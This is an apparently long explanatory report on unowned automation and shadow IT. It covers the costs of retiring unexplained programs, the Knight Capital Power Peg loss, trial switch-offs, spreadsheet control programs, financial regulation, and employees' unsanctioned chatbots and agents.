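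Temporary fixes often have no owner from the start, since nobody expects them to last. *Leaving the Shadow* (Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner, 2020) describes a room-booking tool that began as one unit's workaround and that many others came to use. Fortunately, an in-house team rebuilt it properly and the IT department later took it over. Replacing a system can leave the old one without an owner. In a book chapter on retiring old software, Google describes teams that move on to the successor while something critical still depends on the original. The chapter adds that every organization of reasonable size has projects that people still use but nobody clearly owns.

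### Keeping or retiring an unexplained program

Suppose a manager finds a program that copies a file from one server to another every night, and nobody can tell her why. A proper investigation would cost $10,000, mostly for the time of people who read the code, search other systems for the file and ask around. Even then, there is a 2% chance that they miss a dependent and that switching the program off causes a $500,000 disruption. Retiring the program would save $2,000 a year. With these invented figures, the expected cost of retiring it is

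$10,000 + 2% × $500,000 = $20,000

Three years' savings come to only $6,000, so the company would lose $14,000 on average. It would need ten years to break even.

The manager also has personal reasons to leave the program running. If she switches it off and the payroll fails, everyone will know it was her decision, but if it causes trouble in four years, somebody else may have her job. Budgets also discourage removal, because a team that removes old systems costs money, while Google notes that the costs of doing nothing "are not readily observable".

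Those costs can still be large. The program might overwrite good data after someone changes the file's layout, or an attacker might use its password. The table adds a yearly chance of losing $500,000 from keeping the program.

| Yearly chance of a $500,000 loss | Expected cost of keeping it for three years | Expected cost of retiring it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $6,000 | $20,000 |
| 0.5% | $13,500 | $20,000 |
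| 1% | $21,000 | $20,000 |
| 2% | $36,000 | $20,000 |

The answer reverses at about 0.93% a year. Nobody can tell a program at 0.5% a year from one at 2% by looking at it, so the manager has to weigh a definite cost of $10,000 against a guess.

Bringing an existing program under control can realistically cost several thousand dollars. *A Practical Approach to Managing Spreadsheet Risk in a Global Business* (Lemon and Ferguson, 2010) reports that their consultancy reviewed about 900 critical spreadsheets and databases at an energy company and brought them under control. Each took three to five days of work on average, or $3,000 to $5,000 at an assumed $1,000 a day. Those files had owners who could answer questions, so a program nobody can explain would probably take longer.

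AI may reduce the work of finding an owner. *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that searched one organization's tickets, code history and access logs for the people responsible for 100 of its cloud resources. When an automated process had created a resource, the agents looked for the person who had requested the change. The system found 92% of the owners and a general-purpose coding agent found 55%, on a measure that gives more weight to the people most closely involved. There was no complete list of owners to check against, so these percentages leave out anyone whom both systems missed. Gilat and colleagues work for a security company with an interest in the result.

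If such tools cut the cost of an investigation to $1,000, the manager should retire the program at any yearly risk above 0.33%. Nearly all of the remaining cost would come from the 2% chance of missing something that depends on the program, and knowing the likely owner's name doesn't remove that chance. *Have You Tried Turning It Off (and Not On Again)?*, a Google engineer's USENIX talk, lists among the usual obstacles other systems that rely on the old one "in some long-forgotten way".

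Even a company with excellent records can't automate the whole decision about what to delete. Meta's *Automating product deprecation* (2023) describes software that maps which code and data each product uses and works out a safe order for deleting them. If engineers delete a table before the code that writes to it, the code may fill it up again. Meta had used this software to remove more than 100 million lines of code in five years. But when part of a discontinued product still receives one request a day, a person has to decide whether that matters. Meta designed the software to be cautious because a mistaken deletion may be impossible to undo.

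### How the unowned share builds up

Managers who each make a sensible choice can leave a company with mostly unowned automation. In a simple model, 15% of owned items lose their owner each year, the company retires 5% of all items, and someone adopts 5% of the unowned ones. New items replace the retired ones and start with an owner, so the total stays the same. The unowned share, *u*, stops changing when as many items lose an owner as leave the unowned group:

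0.15 × (1 − *u*) = 0.05 × *u* + 0.05 × *u*

*u* = 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 60%

If a company began with an owner for all its automation, 46% would have no owner after five years and 57% after ten. The rates used here are illustrative, and the Facebook figures can't replace them because they count changes of owner, not cases where automation lost its owner. The next table shows where the share without an owner settles if one assumption changes.

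| Change | Unowned share |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Half as many owned items lose their owner (7.5%) | 43% |
| The company retires twice as many items (10%) | 50% |
| Staff adopt twice as many unowned items (10%) | 50% |
| The company retires the same number, but only owned items | 75% |

The rate at which items lose their owners matters most, since halving it has the same effect as doubling both of the other two rates. People will keep changing jobs, so a company can lower this rate only by making sure someone takes over each item before its owner leaves. The adoption rate has more room to rise. If the company found real owners for half of its unowned items every year, the unowned share would fall to 21%.

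The last row may be closest to what happens in practice. An item with an owner is much easier to retire than one nobody can explain, because the owner usually knows who depends on it. A cleanup that removes only the easy items would therefore leave fewer items, but a larger share of them would have no owner.

The model also assumes a constant total. If the total grew by 10% a year, the unowned share would settle lower, at 43%, because more of the items would be new. The number of unowned items would still eventually grow by 10% a year. Canale and Soulis count an abandoned tool as gone in their model of shadow IT. This model keeps abandoned scripts in the total because a scheduled script can keep running after everyone has abandoned it.

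### Knight Capital's unused code

In August 2012 Knight Capital, a stockbroking firm that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier. The fullest account is in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

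The code, called Power Peg, was part of a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. For a customer who wanted 1,000 shares, it might have sent orders for 100 at a time, counted the shares bought so far and stopped at 1,000. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step earlier in the program, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.

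The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new scheme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote code for the scheme, meant to replace Power Peg, and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Staff installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the installation, and no written procedure required it.

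From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working count.

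Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The system kept trading while technicians searched for the fault. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Power Peg was still on those servers, so it started there too.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades totaling 397 million shares. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of stock it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of other stock, and it lost the $460 million on these positions. The losses brought the firm close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and within a year it had merged with a competitor. The SEC (2013) announced that the case,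 which Knight settled for $12 million, was the first under a rule on brokers' access to the markets.

Leaving Power Peg on the servers in 2003 must have seemed to cost nothing. Yet a yearly chance of about one in 100,000 of losing $460 million would have justified retiring it, given the other figures in the manager's example. Nobody at Knight could have estimated a chance that small, or known how large the loss might be.

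But the loss happened while Knight was removing the code. If its programmers had left Power Peg alone and given the new code a new setting, the server they missed would probably have mishandled only a few orders. Removing old code is therefore risky too, and Knight did it without a second check. The SEC thought that such a check could have prevented the loss and that a test in 2005 could have revealed the broken count. The SEC didn't say whether anyone at Knight was responsible for Power Peg after 2003.

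### What became of 27 shadow systems

To study what organizations do when they discover a shadow system, Fürstenau and colleagues interviewed users, developers, IT managers and consultants about 27 systems in organizations based in Germany or Switzerland.

| Outcome | Systems | Typical circumstances | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off, not replaced | 4 | Faulty, small and not important | Route computer for a waste company's trucks |
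| Replaced | 11 | Faulty, but the task mattered | Excel tool for pricing risks at a reinsurer |
| Taken over by IT | 4 | Sound and widely used, with strict IT rules | Market data system at a savings bank |
| Kept by the business unit | 8 | Sound, with relaxed rules or an overstretched IT department | Natural disaster simulation at a reinsurer |

The organizations discontinued 15 systems and kept 12. The discontinued systems usually had both technical problems, such as outdated software, and human ones, such as dependence on a single employee or supplier. Either kind alone seldom led to a shutdown. The organizations kept six of the eight widely used systems, which fits the manager's calculation, because shutting down a system with more users could harm more people who depend on it.

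Internal politics also affected the outcome. Where the IT department was weak, business units often held on to their systems. In an earlier study of a savings bank, Furstenau and colleagues also linked the survival of shadow systems to shifts in power between business units and central IT. Good relations made replacement easier. At one IT services firm, the man who had built an unauthorized database helped create its successor, so the firm kept his knowledge.

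In most cases the researchers heard about a system from one person, and they didn't follow the systems afterwards, so we can't tell whether the organizations chose well. The study also probably missed programs that nobody could explain, since every system in it had somebody able to talk about it.

### Trial switch-offs

When nobody knows who uses a system, a company can turn it off and wait for complaints, which engineers call a scream test. Microsoft's *Managing resource efficiency in Azure and on-premises datacenters* (2015) describes a gradual version for servers that seemed to do little or nothing. Asking owners had worked badly, because they typically replied that they needed the machine. In the first week of the test, anyone who logged in saw a request to contact the IT department. In the second, the server restarted every four hours. In the third, IT disabled everything the server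 did, and in the fourth it asked for permission to remove the server.

Microsoft put 15,000 servers through this process in seven months and got a response for 98% of them within 30 days, leaving about 300 without one. The wider program removed 7,000 servers. An engineer recalls in Microsoft's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management* that about 15% of all machines were unused, many more than the team had expected. Both accounts promote Microsoft's cloud service, and neither reports how often the company removed something it later needed.

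Before Google shuts down a system, it warns users, then schedules outages that get longer over the final weeks. Teams that didn't know they depended on the system find out while engineers can still turn it back on.

These tests work well for anything people need every week. They work less well for a program needed on one day a year, because a four-week switch-off at a random time has only an 8% chance of including that day. For a program needed on one day each quarter, the chance is about 31%. An accountant who uses a file for the year-end accounts won't complain that it is missing in June. Microsoft made exceptions for disaster recovery servers, which are normally idle, but IT can only exempt the rare uses it knows about.

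Some programs are hard to test at any time of year. If a program sends a warning only when it finds a duplicate payment, its users usually receive nothing from it, so during the test they may take the lack of warnings to mean there are no duplicate payments.

A company could run the test over the year-end, or keep a working copy for 13 months of everything it switches off. The copy might no longer work if other systems have changed, and staff may have forgotten how to do the task by hand. Sometimes accepting the loss is better. Meta gives the example of a feature for an event that takes place every few years, and says building a new one each time is usually better than maintaining unused code in between.

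### When keeping old automation is reasonable

Some old software is excellent. Google gives the example of LaTeX, a typesetting system that people have improved over decades and that now rarely changes. Google recommends removing a system mainly when it is clearly obsolete and a replacement can do the same work, and warns that a badly managed removal may cost more than leaving the system alone. Moving users to an entirely new system has been extremely expensive at Google, often more expensive than planned, and improving the old one bit by bit is usually cheaper.

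Ten years without trouble is weaker evidence that a program is safe than it seems, even though the program has also survived many changes around it. A program with a 5% chance of serious failure each year would still have a 60% chance of getting through ten years without one, and in the manager's example any chance above 0.93% was enough to justify retiring the program. The program may also have made errors that nobody noticed.

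Companies can often reduce the danger without understanding everything a program does. If it only needs to read customer records, IT can take away its permission to change them. This also limits what an attacker could do with the program's password. A Microsoft engineer says hackers often get in through unused servers.

The manager could also investigate the program and then give it an owner. Over three years this would cost $16,000 ($10,000 for the investigation and $6,000 in running costs) and avoid the 2% chance of a disruption. That is cheaper than retirement if the new owner can keep the yearly chance of a $500,000 loss below about 0.27%. The example has so far assumed that the program does nothing useful. If the investigation finds that someone needs the file every night, giving the program an owner could be the better choice even at a higher risk.

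## What inventories, audits and regulation have achieved

Investigating unexplained automation one item at a time is slow, so some large organizations set up a control program for all their spreadsheets and bots. Staff make an inventory, rank the items by importance and name an owner for each important one. They then track versions, have someone other than the builder review the work, and replace the worst items. Regulators expect banks and listed companies to do at least some of this.

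### An energy company's 900 files

The global energy company that Lemon and Ferguson advised went through most of these steps. It relied on thousands of spreadsheets in production, trading and finance. Several errors over a few years led senior executives to order the whole group to fix the problem.

The company searched all its businesses for spreadsheets that affected its financial reports, and its trading arm for spreadsheets that could cause large operational losses. It selected only the most critical, about 700 financial and 200 operational files, for full treatment. Lemon and Ferguson thought that the thousands of lesser spreadsheets left out could together do similar damage.

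Owners entered their files in an online register and updated the details themselves, so the register was maintained by people who would know when something changed. Line managers could use it to see what their departments depended on. Lemon and Ferguson say this approach improved the inventory considerably, but they give no figures.

Each critical file then went through four stages. A reviewer compared it with the company's standards, which called for documentation, clear labels, locked formulas and built-in checks such as control totals. Someone added whatever was missing. A second person checked that the file still worked and ran software to find inconsistent formulas. Finally, the project team met the owner to explain what he or she had to keep doing.

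For version control, each file had a log in which staff recorded every change and the reason for it. Someone independent had to review any change to the file's structure or function. Lemon and Ferguson warn that people tend to stop filling in such logs, so for its most critical spreadsheets the company bought ClusterSeven, software that monitors changes and alerts a reviewer to unusual ones.

At three to five days per file, the 900 files would have taken 2,700 to 4,500 days, or roughly 12 to 20 years of one person's work. A global energy company can spare that much labor, but the time required explains why it didn't do the same for its thousands of other files.

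*Reducing the Risk of Spreadsheet Usage* (Glass, Ford and Dewhurst, 2009) describes how the insurer Amlin partly replaced a spreadsheet. Every six months, some 20 underwriters around the world filled it in to show how much Amlin could lose in disasters such as a hurricane in the Gulf of Mexico. Some of them altered the template to suit local needs, which caused errors when Amlin combined the results. Amlin considered building a database, but that would have been expensive and would have lost the knowledge in the spreadsheet. Instead, it kept one master copy on a server and gave the underwriters a web form, so they could no longer alter a formula or use an old version. A mistake in the master copy would now affect everyone's figures, so Amlin had more reason than before to check it.

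The same steps can apply to bots. Protiviti's *Managing EUDA Risks in Financial Institutions* (2023) counts RPA tools among the applications that users develop and maintain themselves. But a version history shows only changes to the bot, so its owner also needs to be told when the screens and policies it relies on change. Spreadsheet control programs don't usually provide for this.

### What the rules ask for

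The table summarizes the main financial rules that affect end-user tools.

| Rule | Who it is for | What it expects for end-user tools | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Companies listed in the US | Effective controls over spreadsheets used in financial reporting | In force, with a newer audit standard |
| SR 11-7, guidance on models | US banks | Testing and independent review of those that count as models | Replaced in April 2026 by SR 26-2 |
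| BCBS 239, principles on risk data | The largest banks worldwide | Policies and consistent controls where risk reports rely on spreadsheets | Still current, but not itself law |
| SS1/23, principles on models | UK banks that use their own models to set capital | Testing of tools that support business decisions, and more for models | In effect since May 2024 |

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. Section 404 makes managers assess their company's controls over financial reporting, and at larger companies an outside auditor assesses them too. A control is any step that prevents or catches errors, such as a second person's review. Panko and Ordway (2008) explain in *Sarbanes-Oxley* that managers who find even one "material" weakness can't call their controls effective. Under the audit standard they describe, a weakness was material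 if there was more than a remote chance that it would let through a large misstatement, typically 5% of revenue. A 2007 standard requires a "reasonable possibility" instead. Under either standard, a badly controlled spreadsheet can be a material weakness even if it hasn't yet produced an error.

Two professional spreadsheet auditors told Panko that about 5% of spreadsheets contain "show stopper" errors. At that rate, a company with 200 spreadsheets in its financial reporting should expect ten with such errors. The rate is the auditors' impression rather than a measurement, and not all ten would distort the accounts by 5% of revenue. Still, many companies that called their controls effective probably hadn't checked their spreadsheets thoroughly. In Panko's 2005 webcast poll, 16% of respondents said their firm tested nearly all the spreadsheets that mattered to its accounts. Panko and Ordway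 add that by testing, most respondents meant looking a spreadsheet over rather than checking it cell by cell.

American guidance on models has become narrower. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates. JPMorgan's value-at-risk spreadsheets would meet that definition, but the insurance analyst's workbook would not, even at a bank, because the guidance excludes simple arithmetic in spreadsheets. It also excludes generative AI, AI agents and software that follows fixed rules, such as the address bot. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

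SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law, and the Federal Reserve expects banks to choose suitable controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover. Regulators have good reason not to demand a statistical review of every sum, but whether the guidance covers a tool depends on the method it uses, not on how much is at stake. Errors can be expensive even in simple arithmetic that involves no financial theory, as when TransAlta lost US$24 million through mismatched bids.

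The UK's approach covers more. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, includes end-user tools in a broad class of "quantitative methods". If a tool supports business decisions, good practice is to test that it works correctly and that people use it correctly. Models also need checks on their assumptions, and the regulator warns that rule-based tools can become complex enough to need similar checks. Every model has an owner who is accountable for its development and use. The owner may also be the developer, as at JPMorgan, but the people who validate the model should not have helped build it and should have no stake in its approval.

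The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) sets out principles for firms with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. Grant Thornton's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* describes a move to extend the principles to stress-testing models, which banks use to see how they would cope with a crisis. Most firms now report on these models separately, and the change would let them keep one inventory instead of two.

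The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, published BCBS 239 in 2013, after the financial crisis showed that banks couldn't quickly add up their own risks. The committee wants banks to combine risk data largely automatically. Where they still use spreadsheets, it asks for end-user computing policies and other controls that apply across the bank. Banks should also document each manual workaround, explain why it is appropriate and propose ways to reduce its effect.

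The Basel Committee's decisions have no legal force until national authorities adopt them, as its draft *Consolidated guidelines and sound practices* (2026) notes. The draft moved the principles into a chapter on risk data without changing the policy. The Bank of Japan (2026) announced in November that the committee had finalized the consolidated guidelines.

### What supervisors found

Banks were supposed to comply with BCBS 239, the Basel Committee's principles for aggregating risk data, by 2016. The committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) reports that only two of 31 major banks fully complied with every principle in June 2022, though most ratings were at least "largely compliant". The average rating rose by only 0.03 on a four-point scale between 2019 and 2022, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers.

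Average ratings for governance, timeliness and accuracy even fell. Some banks may have got worse, but the Basel Committee says supervisors had also begun inspecting some banks more closely, and the pandemic had exposed existing weaknesses. The Committee also found that banks' programs to comply were often underfunded and got too little attention from their boards.

There is no newer count, but the Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) describes much the same obstacles, including old systems and the difficulty of tracing a figure back to its origin. ECB Banking Supervision (2025) was still pressing euro-area banks to fix "long-standing deficiencies" in their risk reporting. It has blamed these partly on manual processing, according to A-Team Insight, and conceded that fixing them is often costly, slow and risky. In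 Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *UK Deposit Takers Supervision* (2026) tells banks to prioritise correcting any shortcomings under SS1/23 and says poor data still causes problems.

Deloitte's *BCBS 239 Benchmark Survey 2026* (2026) covered the progress of more than 50 banks. Many still had no systematic checks on the quality of data in end-user tools. A large majority couldn't say precisely what they had spent on complying, so they can hardly tell whether the principles have been worth the cost. Deloitte sells advice on this and gains from reporting gaps, but its findings agree with the supervisors'.

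### The British government's business-critical models

After the West Coast rail franchise collapsed, Sir Nicholas Macpherson, the most senior official at the Treasury, reviewed the models that British government departments relied on. In his final report in March 2013, he counted more than 500 business-critical models. Departments checked their models, but the kind and amount of checking varied widely between and within departments.

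Macpherson recommended that one senior person be responsible for each model throughout its life, and that advice based on a model include an account of how staff had checked it. The first recommendation addressed the "limited ownership" that Laidlaw had blamed for the franchise failure. The government followed up in 2015 with the Aqua Book, a guide to producing reliable analysis. When the National Audit Office returned to the subject in 2022, it found that guidance had improved but practice was uneven, and departments still often paid too little attention to uncertainty in their models' results. Like the banks' ratings, these findings are better evidence of whether officials followed the process than of whether their models contained fewer errors.

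### Whether control reduces errors

The energy company could count the files that met its standards, but Lemon and Ferguson don't report how many errors those files contained before or afterwards. Glass and colleagues write that Amlin's process has been "error-free" since the change. Two of the three work for the company that sold Amlin the software, and they don't explain how anyone checked. Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of files with and without a full control program, or of the resulting losses.

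A simple comparison of errors before and after a control program could mislead. Companies often start one after an unusually bad period, as the energy company did, and the next few years would probably be better even if they did nothing.

Well-known failures show that written controls may not be enough. JPMorgan launched its faulty risk model almost ten months after SR 11-7 was issued. At Allfirst, an American subsidiary of Allied Irish Banks, the currency trader John Rusnak hid losses that reached $691 million. Back-office staff were supposed to collect the data for his value-at-risk figure independently, but according to Panko and Ordway, he persuaded them to take it from his own computer, where he had manipulated it. The fraud came out years later, when a back-office supervisor noticed that nobody was confirming Rusnak's trades as the procedures required. These cases don't show how many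 losses controls prevent.

The best evidence for any single step comes from the experiments in which reviewers found about 60% of errors. Suppose that a workbook has 105 separately written formulas, the median in the audits by Powell and colleagues, and that 3.9% of those formulas are wrong. The table shows what would happen if each reviewer found 60% of the remaining errors and nobody added new ones.

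| Independent reviews | Average errors left | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 98% |
| One | 1.6 | 81% |
| Two | 0.7 | 48% |
| Three | 0.3 | 23% |

One review removes most of the errors, but most workbooks still contain at least one error. Reporting only the share of workbooks with errors would therefore make the review look nearly useless. After the first round, real reviewers would catch fewer errors than the table shows, because they tend to miss the same ones as earlier reviewers, especially omissions.

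The energy company could have tested its whole control program with little extra work. It couldn't repair 900 files at once, so it could have repaired them in random order and had outsiders check some repaired files and some still waiting. In Powell and colleagues' study of 25 workbooks, eight had an error that changed a result by more than 10%. If a control program halved that share, from 32% to 16%, checking about 110 files in each group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The checks would take about 90 working days at the 3.25 hours per file that Powell and colleagues spent in their larger audit, compared with at least 2,700 days for the repairs. One company couldn't measure the effect on large losses this way, because they are too rare.

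### Whether strict control drives building underground

The insurance analyst built her workbook in two days. Bringing it up to the energy company's standards would take three to five days, longer than it took to build. If registering the workbook meant doing that work herself, she would have a good reason not to report it, or to describe it as unimportant.

Leaving files off the register can raise a department's compliance rate. If a department has registered 100 files and 60 meet the standards, its rate is 60%. If staff leave 20 of the bad files off, the rate rises to 75%, although no file has improved. A company that rewards managers for compliance may therefore be giving them a reason not to look for missing files.

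Locking files doesn't remove people's reasons for changing them. An Amlin underwriter who still needs a different calculation can copy the results from the web form into a private spreadsheet.

People who favor a more open approach would offer approved tools and an amnesty, a period in which staff can declare what they have built and not be punished for it. An approved tool helps most if it records versions and owners automatically, so that builders get some control without extra work. The energy company's register was quick to use, which probably mattered more than the policy that required it. An amnesty should include help bringing the files up to standard.

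Neither side seems to have published measurements that settle this, but a company could collect its own. It could search its shared drives before and after introducing a stricter rule, and calculate the share of important files that staff had registered. A fall in that share would suggest that people were hiding their work. The search would miss files moved to private laptops or accounts, so it would tend to understate the problem.

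The case against strict control is strongest for small tools, which are easy to build and hide. It is weaker for a workbook that feeds the published accounts, because too many people depend on it for the builder to keep it secret. The energy company's compromise of placing heavy controls on the 900 files that mattered most and requiring much less work from everyone else therefore seems sensible. An amnesty does little for automation that no longer has an owner, because the person who could have declared it may have left years ago.

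## Employees' unsanctioned use of generative AI and agents since 2023

Samsung tried to strictly control employees' use of ChatGPT within months of its release. In April 2023 one of its divisions found three cases in which engineers had uploaded sensitive company information to the chatbot, as Jo reports in *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (2023). KED Global's *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* describes an engineer who wanted ChatGPT to check internal source code for errors. On 1 May the company told staff at one of its biggest divisions to stop using such tools. In a memo summarized by The Japan Times (2023), it warned that the data would be stored on other companies' servers, where Samsung would struggle to delete it and other users might see it. Gordon reports in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (2023) that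 employees who misused the tools risked dismissal.

In a company survey the month before Samsung's ban, 65% of respondents thought generative AI services posed a security risk. Samsung called the ban temporary and was reportedly building its own tools for translation, summaries and programming, so its managers seem to have accepted that engineers found chatbots useful.

### How many employees use chatbots without approval

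*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The university ran the study with KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on AI.

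More than 32,000 of the respondents were workers, and 58% of them used AI at work. Only a third used it weekly or daily, though summaries often describe the 58% as regular users. Canale and Soulis also quote the study's finding that 44% had used AI in ways that broke their employer's policy and 61% had avoided revealing their use. The 61% can't be a share of all workers, because only 58% used AI. If both figures are shares of AI users, about 26% of all workers had broken a policy and about 35% had hidden their use.

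These figures don't measure shadow AI exactly. Of the AI users, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer, so at least 12% used both. A free tool isn't shadow AI if the employer allows it, and an employee can break policy while using an approved tool, for example by entering a customer's medical details.

Much of the difference between surveys comes from how they word the question. In a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn survey of 31,000 people, 78% of those who used AI at work brought their own tools. That 78% could include people whose employers had no AI policy to break. Microsoft also sells AI tools to employers, so it benefits if they conclude that staff need an approved one.

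IBM, which sells security services, reported in 2025 that one in five of the organizations it studied had suffered a data breach involving shadow AI. All of the organizations had suffered some kind of breach, so the share among organizations in general is probably lower. Those with a lot of shadow AI paid $670,000 more per breach on average. Shadow AI may have raised the cost, but poor management may also explain both the shadow AI and the more expensive breaches.

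Reco's *The State of Agent Security 2026* reports 414 unsanctioned AI tools per 1,000 employees at small and mid-size firms. The share of employees who use such tools can't be calculated from this figure, because one person may have tried ten tools and 200 people may share another. Reco sells security software to deal with unsanctioned AI tools.

*From Frontier to Shadow AI* draws on interviews by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, which has less commercial interest in the subject. Between December 2025 and April 2026, its researchers spoke to 32 managers and specialists at 27 organizations that run communications, energy or water services. Managers at all but one organization described unsanctioned chatbot use as common, and one guessed that it involved 80% or 90% of staff. It continued after employers had introduced approved tools. Managers at the remaining organization credited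 early and thorough blocking, though they might not have known about chatbots on employees' own phones. These were senior people's impressions, but the organizations were tightly regulated, so one would expect less shadow AI there than elsewhere.

The interviewees described people asking a chatbot questions and using the answers themselves. The researchers found no evidence of unsanctioned agents. Agents were already common among software developers. Canale and Soulis cite a security company's scan of almost 10,000 developers' computers, just over half of which had at least one program installed that connects agents to tools or data. An average for all employees therefore describes neither group well.

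### What remains after the employee stops

Pasting text into a chatbot can leak data permanently, but it leaves no software running. If Samsung's engineers had stopped using ChatGPT, the code they had uploaded would still have been on another company's server, but no process at Samsung would have failed. If an employee saves a formula or script that a chatbot wrote, however, the company has one more home-made tool, with the usual problems of such tools.

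Agents can leave much more behind. Suppose the colleague who inherited the insurance analyst's workbook sets up an agent to do the monthly job, using his password for the shared drive and mailbox. On the first of each month, the agent automatically collects the regional figures, updates the workbook and emails the total to the finance team. One month an office sends its figures as a scanned page, so the agent writes a script to read them and keeps it for next time. After a year there are four such scripts, and the colleague hasn't read any of them.

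Suppose an employee sets up an agent that sends the finance team a figure. If the agent uses his account, it stops working when he leaves and the company closes the account, so the finance team no longer gets the figure. If it uses a shared account, it keeps running after he leaves. If he only moves to another department, his account stays open, and the agent may keep access that he no longer needs.

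Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports on a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry association. The article names no sponsor. Respondents could give more than one answer about how agents got access; 43% said their organizations' agents used shared or generic accounts, 31% said agents worked under a person's identity, and 36% said each agent had its own identity. Fifteen percent were unsure who was responsible when an agent did something unwanted.

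Employees can create such an agent without writing code. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, describes a report by the security company Nudge Security on agents that staff build inside customer databases and project trackers. These agents often run with the employee's own credentials, and security tools that monitor laptops and logins can miss them.

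### When agents' leftovers multiply

The four scripts are what Canale and Soulis call second-order shadow IT, because an unapproved tool made them. If one of the scripts calls a language model and can write scripts of its own, it could create a third order without anyone's involvement. Canale and Soulis also model the growth that would follow.

Let *X* be the number of unapproved items in a company this month, such as scripts, automations and connections between programs, and let *A* be the number of employees who use unapproved agents. Then

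*X* next month = (1 − *δ* + *σφ*) × *X* + *ρA*

Here *δ* is the share of items that disappear each month because the company retires them or people abandon them. The share of items that can create others by themselves is *φ*, and each of those creates *σ* new items a month. Each employee who uses an agent adds *ρ* items a month.

The threshold is where *σφ* equals *δ*. Below it, items disappear faster than they reproduce, and once *A* stops rising, *X* settles at *ρA* / (*δ* − *σφ*). Above it, the number in the first brackets is greater than 1, and *X* grows exponentially even if no more employees start using agents.

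In this example, a company has 100 employees who all use agents. Each employee creates one item every two months, so *ρ* is 0.5 and together they add 50 items a month. One item in five can create others, also at a rate of one every two months. Every 100 items therefore include 20 that create ten more a month between them, so *σφ* is 10%. The table starts from zero items and compares losing 15% of items a month with losing 5%. These two rates and the 10% match an illustration by Canale and Soulis.

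| Months | Items if 15% disappear each month | Items if 5% disappear each month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 260 | 340 |
| 12 | 460 | 800 |
| 24 | 710 | 2,230 |
| 60 | 950 | 17,680 |

If 15% disappear, the number approaches 1,000, or ten per employee, but if only 5% do, it never levels off. After six months, though, the two companies would look much alike, and managers with the inventories most companies have probably couldn't tell which one they were running.

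A company that stays below the threshold still ends up with more shadow IT than before. In Canale and Soulis's illustration, ordinary shadow IT settles at one item per employee, while the company that loses 15% of its items a month settles at ten. Part of the increase comes from people building things faster. Even without any reproduction, that company would settle at about 330 items in total.

Canale and Soulis chose the model's numbers to show the two outcomes rather than measuring them, and they don't claim that any organization is above the threshold. The rates also stay constant in the model, whereas a real company would run out of useful tasks, computing budget or patience long before it had 177 items per employee.

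Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of *σ*, which makes it the weakest part of the model. They cite a study of how people use agents' tools, in which the share of use that changed something, rather than just reading or analysing, rose from 27% to 65% in little more than a year. This shows that agents do more, but it doesn't show that the things they make go on to make others. A company could get a first estimate of *σ* by picking 100 scripts that agents had written and counting what those scripts created over the next three months. If the count were zero, the model would reduce to ordinary shadow IT with a faster rate of building.

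### Surveys of unknown agents

The most widely quoted figure on unsanctioned agents is that 82% of enterprises have some they don't know about. *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (Simko, 2026), an article from Token Security, cites it, for example. The figure comes from an online survey of 418 IT and security professionals that the Cloud Security Alliance conducted in January 2026 (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

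The respondents had reported something narrower. In the previous year, 82% had discovered at least one agent or automated workflow that security or IT staff hadn't known about, and 41% had done so more than once. Those agents are no longer unknown, although the companies that found them have probably missed others. "Workflow" may also include automation without a language model. Just over half of the respondents (51%) had found such agents among internal scripts and automations, where home-made tools have long accumulated.

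A company that searches carefully will find more unknown agents and have more reason for confidence afterwards. The 82% therefore need not contradict the 68% who were highly confident that they could see their agents, although the alliance thinks it does. A low discovery rate could just as easily mean that nobody had looked as that there were few unknown agents to find.

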